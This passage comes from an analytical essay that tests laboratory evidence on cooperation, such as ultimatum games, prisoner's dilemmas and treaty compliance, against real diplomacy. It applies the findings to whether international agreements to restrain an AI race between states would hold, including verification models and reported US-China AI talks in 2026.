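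Finalists seem to have judged the jackpot against what it might have been. In early episodes, doubling the largest possible jackpot made them more than 12 percentage points more likely to split whatever they ended up playing for. Finalists were also 21 percentage points less likely to split with someone who had earlier voted to remove them from the show. Because they had talked beforehand and were on television, their rate of cooperation is not directly comparable with rates from anonymous games.

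Online poker resembles some disputes between states more closely, because the last players in a tournament can agree to divide the prize money instead of playing on. Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe a study of 1,246 tournaments with an average prize pool of about $80,000. Players proposed a deal in 65 percent of the tournaments and reached one in 31 percent, so just over half of the attempts failed. The size of the prize made little difference.

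Higher stakes thus make people less willing to refuse a poor offer, but they do not eliminate cooperation or make proposers noticeably greedier. The elites in LeVeck's study demanded $31, but they would probably accept a smaller share if they personally had a lot to lose by refusing.

### Does play in the laboratory predict conduct outside it?

In a well-known critique, Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, describe a choice as a compromise between money and doing what seems right. In simplified form, their model is

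utility = moral payoff (choice, stakes, norms, scrutiny) + money payoff (choice, stakes).

In a typical experiment, little money is at stake and the participants know that a researcher is studying them. Both conditions give moral concerns more weight in participants' choices. According to Chicago Booth's *The Science of Economics*, Levitt and List therefore expect laboratory results to overstate altruism compared with situations where more is at stake. Participants also bring norms and past experiences that the experimenter cannot control.

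List had found an example among sports card dealers. In an experiment, dealers who received a higher price supplied better cards in return, but in the actual market, dealers with little prospect of repeat business mostly did not.

Scrutiny may affect negotiators differently. An official at a summit has a larger audience, including ministers, allies and journalists, than one playing an anonymous online game. These observers may approve of firmness rather than kindness. In experiments described in earlier sections, accountability to one's own side increased competition.

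Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, tested directly whether people's choices in games were related to their behavior elsewhere. The same people played several games, had chances to act generously outside the laboratory, and reported their past behavior. The games explained little of either kind of behavior. According to LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, only one of forty correlations between a game and an outside situation was significant, and none was after correction for the number of tests. Chance alone would produce about two significant correlations.

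Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez also reviewed earlier studies. About 40 percent of the reported correlations were significant, and the average correlation was 0.14, so play in the game accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in behavior outside it. The correlations are probably weak partly because a single decision is a noisy measure of a person's character. If only half of the variation in each measure reflects a stable trait, a true correlation of 0.3 will appear as 0.15.

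Studies that find a clearer link tend to use a game that resembles a dilemma the participants face in daily life. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt (2011) studied Brazilian fishermen who shared the same waters. Those who contributed more in a public goods game used nets and traps with larger openings, which let young fish and shrimp escape, as did those who were more patient. Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld (2010) compared 49 groups that managed forests in Ethiopia. Groups with more conditional cooperators had forests in better condition, and conditional cooperators spent more time on patrol. In both studies, however, years of successful cooperation may have taught people to cooperate in the games.

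None of the elite experiments in earlier sections tested whether officials who cooperate in a game are more accommodating in real negotiations. The closest evidence from people with public roles is the study from Mozambique, where leaders who had taken community money also attracted bribes in a game.

In a working paper, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) criticized only games that measure social preferences, not laboratory experiments in general. A game may predict poorly who will cooperate and still show what makes people cooperate more. For example, letting players talk could raise everyone's cooperation by the same amount even if nobody's score in the game predicted how they behaved elsewhere.

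### Delegates, instructions and ratification

Unlike a player who refuses $20 in a laboratory game, a delegate who refuses a treaty may lose nothing personally, and may even gain credit at home for standing firm, whatever the country gives up. The evidence on high stakes therefore probably applies better to a cabinet that will have to live with the outcome than to the delegate.

Delegates' own preferences also matter less when, as Dietrich and colleagues point out, ambassadors and military representatives in international organizations can bargain only within instructions from their capitals. In July 1982, the American negotiator Paul Nitze and his Soviet counterpart Yuli Kvitsinsky worked out a compromise on missiles in Europe during a walk in the woods near Geneva. Both governments rejected it, an outcome that an experiment on the two men might have missed even if it had correctly predicted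 their agreement.

The political scientist Robert Putnam called negotiations between states two-level games, because a deal has to satisfy both the other country and the people at home who must approve it. Suppose an agreement creates gains of 100 for countries A and B to divide. Each delegate would accept as little as 30, so A's share could be anywhere from 30 to 70. But A's legislature will ratify only if A gets at least 45, and B's only if B gets at least 50, so A's share must be between 45 and 50. If A's legislature insisted on at least 55, there would be no deal, although the two delegates could have agreed on one.

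Such constraints can also help a delegate. Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator who cannot concede may get better terms, provided the other side believes that the negotiator cannot concede. If A's delegate can prove that the legislature will reject anything under 45, B must offer at least 45 or go without an agreement.

Failing to ratify a treaty also differs from defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, which offers only cooperation and defection, because a government can stay out of a treaty and still do most of what it requires. The US Senate voted down the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, three years after the United States signed it, but the country conducted no nuclear test explosions in the following quarter century.

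Staff, lawyers and time also change the game. A student in a repeated dilemma may choose within seconds, while a ministry can study a draft for months. The extra time should reduce simple mistakes, but it need not increase cooperation, because some cooperation among beginners is a mistake. Lawyers can define what counts as a violation, which reduces the risk that one side punishes the other over a misunderstanding, but they can also look for loopholes.

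Perhaps most importantly, negotiators can change the rules, while most laboratory players have to accept the payoffs they are given. Governments can add inspections, compensate a country that would lose from a deal, or divide a large concession into small steps. Laboratory groups did much better when they could agree on their own system of fines.

On the other hand, governments get less practice than experimental subjects. Students often need many games before they respond properly to the prospect of future rounds. Countries often negotiate trade disputes but may negotiate only one or two major treaties on a particular weapon in a generation. Their experience comes from games with different payoffs, and it may mislead them.

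### Who negotiates, and who replaces them

Experiments assign participants to situations at random, but governments choose their negotiators deliberately. Sheffer and colleagues point out that the choice to enter a negotiation is not random either. This makes it hard to learn from real negotiations how politicians bargain in general, and equally hard to predict a particular negotiation from how the average politician behaves.

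The choice of negotiator can matter a lot even when the pool of candidates stays the same. Suppose officials' minimum demands in a $100 ultimatum game average $31, as among LeVeck's elites, with a standard deviation of $16. If a government picks one of three officials, its negotiator will demand about $45 on average if it picks the one with the highest demand and about $17 if it picks the one with the lowest. The average elite offer of $43 would satisfy the typical official in the pool but not the typical negotiator chosen for toughness.

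Governments can also replace a negotiator who concedes too much or makes no progress. The people who finish a long negotiation may therefore have little in common with those who started it. A minister who wants a deal can appoint someone who wants one too, so the choice of negotiator may reveal what the government intends.

Replacing leaders can help sustain an agreement. Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith (2000) modeled a strategy in which a state punishes the leader who cheated rather than the whole country, and cooperates again once that leader is gone. With the payoffs from the first section, a country in mutual defection earns 1 point per round. If its rival will cooperate with a new leader, voters can raise this to 3 by removing the old one. This gives a leader who wants to stay in office a reason not to cheat that is absent from games with permanent players.

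A change of leader can also end cooperation that was working, a risk that two laboratory players who have built up trust do not face. The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, after a change of president, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the agreed limits.

### Reciprocity between states

Dietrich and colleagues advise against using elite experiments to study state behavior that researchers can observe directly, such as votes at the United Nations or economic sanctions. Records of these actions provide a separate test of whether states behave like the conditional cooperators in the laboratory.

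Political scientists have built such records from news reports. They classify each reported event between two countries and score it on a scale from conflict to cooperation. On Joshua Goldstein's widely used scale, a military attack scores −10 and an offer of military aid scores 8.3. They then add up the scores for each week or month to get a series that tracks how each country treated the other.

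In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Goldstein and John Freeman used event data to study relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China during the Cold War. Their statistical method estimates how a country's behavior depends on its own past behavior and on how others have treated it. For two countries, a simple version is

Aₜ = k + bAₜ₋₁ + cBₜ₋₁ + error,

where Aₜ is how cooperatively A treats B in month t, and Bₜ₋₁ is how B treated A the month before. The coefficient b measures inertia, and c measures reciprocity. Goldstein and Freeman found both. The three powers tended to continue what they had been doing, but they also answered cooperation with cooperation and hostility with hostility.

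Inertia affects how much a friendly gesture can achieve. Suppose b is 0.4 and c is 0.2, and B treats A 10 points better for a single month. A cooperates 2 points more in the next month and 0.8 points more in the month after, and the effect soon disappears. If B keeps up the better treatment, A's cooperation eventually settles 3.3 points higher. A government that tries one concession and sees little response may therefore give up too early.

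Later studies found reciprocity in other conflicts, though not consistently. Goldstein and Jon Pevehouse (1997) found signs in the Bosnian war of both reciprocity and bullying, in which one side exploits restraint and gives way to pressure. James Morrow (2007) studied the twentieth century's wars and found that warring states tended to respond in kind to violations of the laws of war, more strongly when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Compliance was better on chemical weapons, which commanders control, than on the treatment of civilians and prisoners, where individual soldiers can commit violations that nobody ordered. This resembles the laboratory finding that errors and unclear information make cooperation harder to sustain.

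Event data drawn from newspapers miss secret cooperation and secret cheating. A common threat can also make two countries friendlier at the same time, which can look like reciprocity. Even where reciprocity is real, the data cannot show whether leaders repay cooperation out of a sense of fairness or because they want more cooperation.

### Why treaty records look so good

Governments break relatively few of the treaties they sign, partly because of which governments chose to sign them. This record is therefore weaker evidence against the prediction that governments will defect than it seems.

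Suppose 60 of 100 countries would stay below a limit on some weapon even without a treaty, and 40 would exceed it. Fifty of the first group and 10 of the second join the treaty, and 5 of those 10 stay below the limit because they joined. As a result, 55 of the 60 members (92 percent) stay below the limit, compared with 10 of the 40 nonmembers (25 percent). The gap is 67 percentage points, but the treaty changed the behavior of only 5 members, or 8 percent.

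George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) added that many treaties require governments to do little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance with such treaties is poor evidence of how states would behave under one that strongly tempted them to cheat.

Researchers have tried to separate the effect of making an international commitment from differences between the countries that make it and those that don't. Beth Simmons (2000) found that countries that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments mostly kept to it. Jana von Stein (2005) argued that selection explained much of this, because the countries that accepted the rule already differed from the others. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that the commitment still had an effect when they compared similar countries. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) estimated how willing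 each state was to make treaty commitments in general. After accounting for this, they found that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

So treaties can probably restrain states, but less than a simple comparison of members and nonmembers suggests. A laboratory experiment avoids this bias by assigning the rules at random, but its players are not states.

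### Directions and rates

Many experimenters never intended their games to resemble a summit. The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) that many experiments test what a theory predicts under certain conditions, and that the theory, rather than the result, applies outside the laboratory. He used the example of Harry Harlow's experiments, in which infant monkeys preferred a cloth "mother" to a wire one that gave milk. No wild monkey faces that choice, but the result undermined the theory that infants become attached to their mothers only because their mothers feed them.

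In Barrett and Dannenberg's climate games, cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain about the threshold. Governments that do not know where a threshold lies face the same incentive problem, although other pressures on them may be stronger. Countries would not be expected to contribute the same share of their wealth as the students did of their chips.

An experiment can therefore support a prediction about direction, such as that talking raises cooperation, or about a rate, such as that 63 percent of players will cooperate after talking. The rate depends on the payoffs, the people, their experience and everything else in the experiment. The direction can stay the same even when all of these change, because those changes affect both the players who talk and those who don't.

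The size of an effect is less reliable than its direction. The American studies that Yuan and colleagues combined suggest that communication raises cooperation from 50 to about 63 percent, multiplying the odds of cooperation by 1.7. If communication multiplied the odds by the same amount everywhere, it would raise cooperation from 10 to 16 percent among very reluctant players and from 90 to 94 percent among very willing ones.

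The direction of an experimental effect is more credible when it holds for different people and payoffs. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that a greater temptation to exploit a cooperator reduced cooperation among both students and non-students. The effect of punishment is less consistent. Balliet and Van Lange reviewed 83 studies with 7,361 participants in 18 societies and found that punishment raised cooperation more where people trusted each other more. Rival states have little trust in each other, so sanctions between them may achieve less than experiments in high-trust countries suggest.

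| Finding | Does the direction carry over to states? | Why the rate does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rises when future dealings matter more | Probably. Theory supports it, and states often reciprocate. | With the same chance of another round, cooperation ranged from about a third to 86 percent. |
| A greater temptation to defect lowers cooperation | Probably. It holds for students and non-students. | Governments' payoffs are unknown and partly negotiable. |
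| Talking raises cooperation | Probably, although state legislators barely responded to it. | Diplomats already talk constantly, so no state starts from silence. |
| Unclear information makes cooperation harder to keep up | Probably. Compliance with the laws of war fits this pattern. | It depends on how often monitoring fails. |
| Cooperation falls near a known end | Probably, if the end is really fixed. | Ten laboratory rounds do not correspond to any number of years. |
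| Punishment raises cooperation | Only under some conditions. Trust matters, and rivals may punish unfairly. | Contributions differed widely between cities playing the same game. |
| Groups compete more than individuals | Uncertain. Experienced teams cooperated at least as much. | It depends on practice, the payoffs and accountability. |
| Experienced elites refuse low offers | Partly. Higher stakes make refusal rarer. | Delegates follow instructions, and governments select them. |
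| Costly signals make a state more credible | Probably, on average. | Suspicious observers respond much less. |
| Officials are overconfident | Probably for quick, unaided judgments, but not for all written forecasts. | It depends on how hard the questions are. |

The table leaves out some important findings from crisis simulations, such as officials' restraint with nuclear weapons, because players risked nothing real and even the direction of some effects is hard to judge.

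The record of similar agreements, corrected as far as possible for which states joined them, is a better starting point than experiments for estimating a rate, such as the chance that a particular agreement will last ten years. Experiments can't supply that rate, but they can help adjust the estimate, for instance downwards if monitoring is poor or upwards if the parties expect to need each other for a long time.

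## What the findings imply for predictions that AI agreements will collapse

Some writers predict that governments will never agree to hold back advanced AI, or that any such agreement will soon collapse. They are mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, and superintelligence, which would do them far better. They give three main reasons:

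- The first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage, so no country can afford to wait. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in 2024 and called the idea of a safety treaty "fanciful." A philosophy teacher quotes him in the 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*.
- The race has an end, after which restraint is worthless. Hunter Ash, whom the essay also quotes, argued in 2026 that a country that loses cannot build its own system in retaliation. If both sides know when the end will come, backward induction implies that they will defect from the start.
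- Cheating is too hard to detect. Ash also thinks it would be nearly impossible to enforce compliance with a treaty.

Similar ideas have reached governments. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended in 2024 that the country start a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. They also quote President Trump as saying that whoever wins AI wins. When prominent scientists called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that a ban would hand China an enormous advantage, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

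### A race for a decisive prize

Much of this debate builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

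The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1:

| What each team knows | Disaster if e = 1 | Disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

In the model, the teams play once and cannot make agreements, so it can show why each would cut corners but not whether a treaty would hold. Lower enmity reduces the danger in every row. Knowledge of capabilities increases it, partly because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has reason to take more risks. If this is right, inspectors could do harm by revealing exactly how far each side has got, unless they also confirm that both are keeping to a limit.

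Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask when two countries would hold back. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. If either country accelerates, both bear an expected cost c from accidents, misuse or war. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating against a cautious rival then pays if

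(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 16, but when c is above 16, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, as in a stag hunt. Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c is, because once one country accelerates, the other bears the danger whether or not it accelerates too.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the decisive advantage AI could give the winner of a race is itself a reason not to race. A system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's military would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, and success would give a few people at home enormous power. Informed and rational states would therefore prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others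 to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, which has the structure of a stag hunt.

How great the danger has to be depends on how bad a disaster would be. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* compares a safe victory worth W with a disaster that costs D. If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone gets 0. A country that builds it alone, with a probability q of disaster, expects (1 − q)W − qD. This is negative, so that pausing is the best reply to a pause, if

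q > W / (W + D).

If a disaster is as bad as victory is good, q must exceed 50 percent, but if it is nine times as bad, q need only exceed 10 percent.

Roussel and colleagues add differences in capability. In their model, a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster. By their formulas, if the winner takes everything and the two states are equally capable, a mutual pause is an equilibrium once a disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Each state would pause regardless of what the other did only if that ratio were above 8.9. If one state is so far behind that its rival would win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, the weaker state won't pause unless the ratio is at least 3.6. If the loser could still expect 30 percent of the value of winning, that figure would fall to 2.2.

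These replies show that restraint can be an equilibrium, but governments may still fail to reach it. In Yoder and Haynes's trust experiment, pairs of players who both preferred mutual cooperation often ended up competing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also describes conditions in which firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Governments may also disagree about the danger. If a disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, a government would want to race against a cautious rival if it put the risk at 5 percent, but not at 20 percent.

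### When the end is near

Abraham and colleagues think a game with a known last round describes an AI race poorly, because AGI could arrive in any round and would end the game. Until then, the countries earn ordinary returns from AI.

Suppose these returns are the payoffs from the first section (T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1), and let a be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. If both countries play grim trigger, restraint is an equilibrium when

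c > a(0.5 − x)(A − B) + (1 − a)(T − P) − (1 − a)(R − P)/a.

Suppose coming first is worth 1,000 more than coming second and x is 0.3. At a 2 percent chance of arrival per round, restraint holds even if acceleration carries no shared harm, because future returns are worth so much. For restraint to hold at 10 percent, the shared harm must be above 5.6, and at 50 percent it must be above 100.

An agreement could hold while AGI seems distant and fail once both governments think it is close. Governments that foresee this have less to lose by cheating earlier, so cooperation could still unravel without a known last round. The model assumes a constant chance of AGI arriving, so it does not show how early cooperation would unravel.

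People in laboratory games cooperate far more than backward induction predicts, even when they know when the game will end, and Fong found signs that members of Congress repay favors even as they retire. These results weaken the claim that an agreement with a known end will fail from the start. Cooperation could still break down near the end, since experienced players in Embrey's games almost never cooperated in the final round. Governments may therefore do better to renew an agreement well before it expires.

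### What one ruinous betrayal does to trust

Conditional cooperators make restraint worthwhile only if being exploited once is affordable. The section on laboratory dilemmas derived the required belief, μ, that a partner will cooperate until betrayed:

μ ≥ (P − S) / [(P − S) + (N − 1)(R − P)].

With ten rounds and the usual payoffs, the second term in the denominator is 9 × 2 = 18. The required belief then depends on P − S, the loss from being exploited once.

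| Loss from being exploited once | Required belief |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 18 | 50% |
| 50 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

Rivals could easily believe that the other side has a 5 percent chance of cooperating, but 74 percent is much harder to believe. Swiss officers expected only 41 percent of officers from another platoon to cooperate, although they played that game only once. The required belief approaches certainty as the loss from cooperating with a defector grows. The experiments on conditional cooperation therefore do little to answer the argument that a decisive prize will make agreements collapse.

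The temptation T does not appear in the formula, because a player who cooperates at first can still collect it in the last round. What destroys trust here is the size of the victim's loss. Starting from a loss of 50, three changes would bring the required belief down:

- If early detection limited the loss to 5, the required belief would be 22 percent.
- If the game lasted 100 rounds instead of ten, it would be 20 percent.
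- If racing by either side cost both sides 10 points in each round, it would be about 30 percent. Exploiting a cooperator would then earn −5 instead of 5, so even the last round would offer no temptation.

The last change is a simple version of Katzke and Futerman's argument. None of the three changes would help if the first betrayal ended the contest at once, because the victim would have no later rounds in which to recover or retaliate.

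### Cheating that is hard to see

Abraham and colleagues agree with Ash that punishment can't work unless countries can detect cheating, but papers differ on how easy detection would be. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, conditions under which verification has worked before. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Both could be right, since a huge data center may be visible even if nobody can measure the abilities of the systems inside it. In that case, a limit on computing facilities would be easier to check than a limit on capabilities.

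Detection does not have to be perfect. Suppose inspectors discover secret cheating with probability d in each round, after which cooperation ends for good. Comparing the cheater's expected earnings with an honest player's gives the condition for restraint:

d ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / [δ(R − P)].

| Temptation to cheat (T), with δ = 0.9 | Detection needed per round |
|---|---|
| 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 20 | 94% |
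| Above 21 | No rate is enough |

Weak inspections can protect an ordinary agreement, but even perfect inspections fail if a single round of cheating is valuable enough. In that case, inspectors would have to find preparations for a breakthrough before it happened.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent party. Players in noisy laboratory games coped with errors by forgiving a first defection, and forgiving strategies earned well. Governments could likewise forgive a late report or a slightly oversized data center, but not a violation that might decide the race. If a treaty limited early steps, such as building new computing facilities, a first violation would still be reversible.

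### A laboratory version of the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of online participants act as rival companies. In every round, each participant chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more points immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and if the two tied, each got 50.

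A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90 percent. They analyzed the choices of 338 people. The expected earnings below are for a nine-round race, the average length under these rules.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | One Unsafe choice against a Safe rival | Both always Unsafe | Choices that were Unsafe |
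|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 | 56% |

Participants chose Unsafe more than half the time, even when constant Unsafe play would leave both players with almost nothing. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected more Safe choices when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no difference. One possible reason is that, under the game's payoffs, a single Unsafe choice against a rival who always plays Safe turns a tie into a win at little risk. Raising the maximum risk hardly changes this temptation. Even a great danger from all-out racing may therefore do little to discourage occasional cheating.

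The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled after the rival had done so, equivalent to the probability rising from 50 to 70 percent, for example. This fits conditional cooperation, but the researchers had not planned the analysis. In another analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the effect was smaller and just missed statistical significance. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker still, because the direction of the effect depends on how the analysis treats earlier choices.

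The participants were not officials, played for small sums, had no chance to practice and could not talk to each other. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the company that suffered it, whereas a disaster with superintelligence could hurt everyone. Because participants had no agreement to keep or break, the experiment is best treated as evidence of what happens without one.

Policy experts may not respond to technical risk as the models assume either. In the Taiwan crisis game described earlier, the accuracy of an AI weapon system had no significant effect on what national security experts recommended. If officials pay as little attention to the reliability of advanced AI, growing danger alone will not turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

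### What could make officials worse at keeping agreements

The race models treat each government as a single selfish, rational player. Earlier sections described several ways people depart from that assumption, some of which would hurt an agreement. The table gives a judgment of how much each of four remedies would help.

| Behavior | Better verification | Equal terms | Repeated contact | Calibration training |
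|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting unequal terms | Little | Yes | Partly, as each side learns what the other will accept | No |
| Groups competing with groups | Partly, by reducing fear | Little | Yes, if each side reciprocates | No |
| Accountability to constituents | Partly, by giving negotiators evidence to show skeptics | Partly, by making a deal easier to defend | Little | No |
| Overconfidence | Partly, about the rival's progress | No | Little | Partly |
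| Misread signals | Yes | Little | Partly | Partly |

Countries would find it hard to agree on what counts as equal. A freeze at current levels would apply the same rule to everyone but preserve the leader's advantage. The country behind might refuse even if racing would leave it worse off, just as LeVeck's elites were prepared to turn down low offers. Higher stakes make such refusals rarer. But in Roussel and colleagues' model, even a purely selfish country has less reason to pause when it is behind. Sharing the benefits of AI would address both the unfairness and the selfish incentive to keep racing.

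Groups compete both because they fear being exploited and because they want to come out ahead, and inspections reduce only the fear. Practice may do more to make them cooperate. In open-ended games, teams of students began less cooperative than individuals but later cooperated at least as much. Rival governments will get few chances to practice cooperating on superintelligence itself, so they would have to learn through smaller agreements first.

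Accountability may be the hardest problem for these remedies to solve. In the Southampton experiment, accountability nearly doubled competition among group members. Officials will find it hard to defend restraint at home when their president has said that whoever wins AI wins. Yet negotiators may misjudge what voters want, as American foreign policy elites often do. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Showing officials such polls might help more than any of the four remedies, although public support could fall once opponents attack a specific treaty.

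Overconfidence could make officials underestimate the danger. If a disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, an official who is 95 percent sure that a system will be safe has a reason to race, while one who is 85 percent sure does not. The officials in Friedman's survey were overconfident by far more than 10 points. The survey asked about world affairs, so the size of the error may not carry over, but even a small difference in confidence can change the decision. Two minutes of training made officials more cautious, but nobody has tested whether it would change their judgment of a favored national project.

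Officials may also be too sure of winning. As an earlier section explained, no deal is possible if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 plus the combined harm they expect from the contest, measured as a share of the prize. A dangerous race therefore leaves more room for optimism. If each side expects racing to do it harm worth 30 percent of the prize, both can put their chances at 80 percent and still reach a deal. They lose that room if they expect little harm because they are also overconfident that they can control what they build.

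Misread signals could start a race that neither side wanted. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American rush to build it first might provoke China to race. Inspections could help by giving each government evidence other than its rival's statements. Judging by how Americans responded to Iran's concessions, inspections would persuade suspicious officials less than others.

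### What the governments are negotiating

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (June 2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement. The United States and China have since taken some steps towards one. After a September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments described the dialogue's purpose in almost the same words, as an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

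Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By November 28, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A weaker source, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), reports that the leaders also agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining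 it.

The competition has continued alongside the talks. The United States tightened restrictions on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved afterwards. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations.

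None of these commitments, as the governments have described them, limits how powerful an AI system either country may build, so they do not yet test the prediction that such a limit would collapse. An incident channel is more like a coordination problem, since both sides gain if an accident is not mistaken for an attack. It could reduce the misunderstandings that damage cooperation in noisy games, and it gives officials a reason to keep meeting.

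Keeping these commitments would still be weak evidence that either government would accept a limit that required a large sacrifice. In Kydd's model of reassurance, a first step builds trust only if it requires a sacrifice that a hostile state would refuse to make. Promising to involve humans in military decisions requires little sacrifice as long as neither side has said what counts as involvement or how the other could check. Under a temporary limit on new computing facilities, open to inspection, both countries would give up more and learn more about each other.
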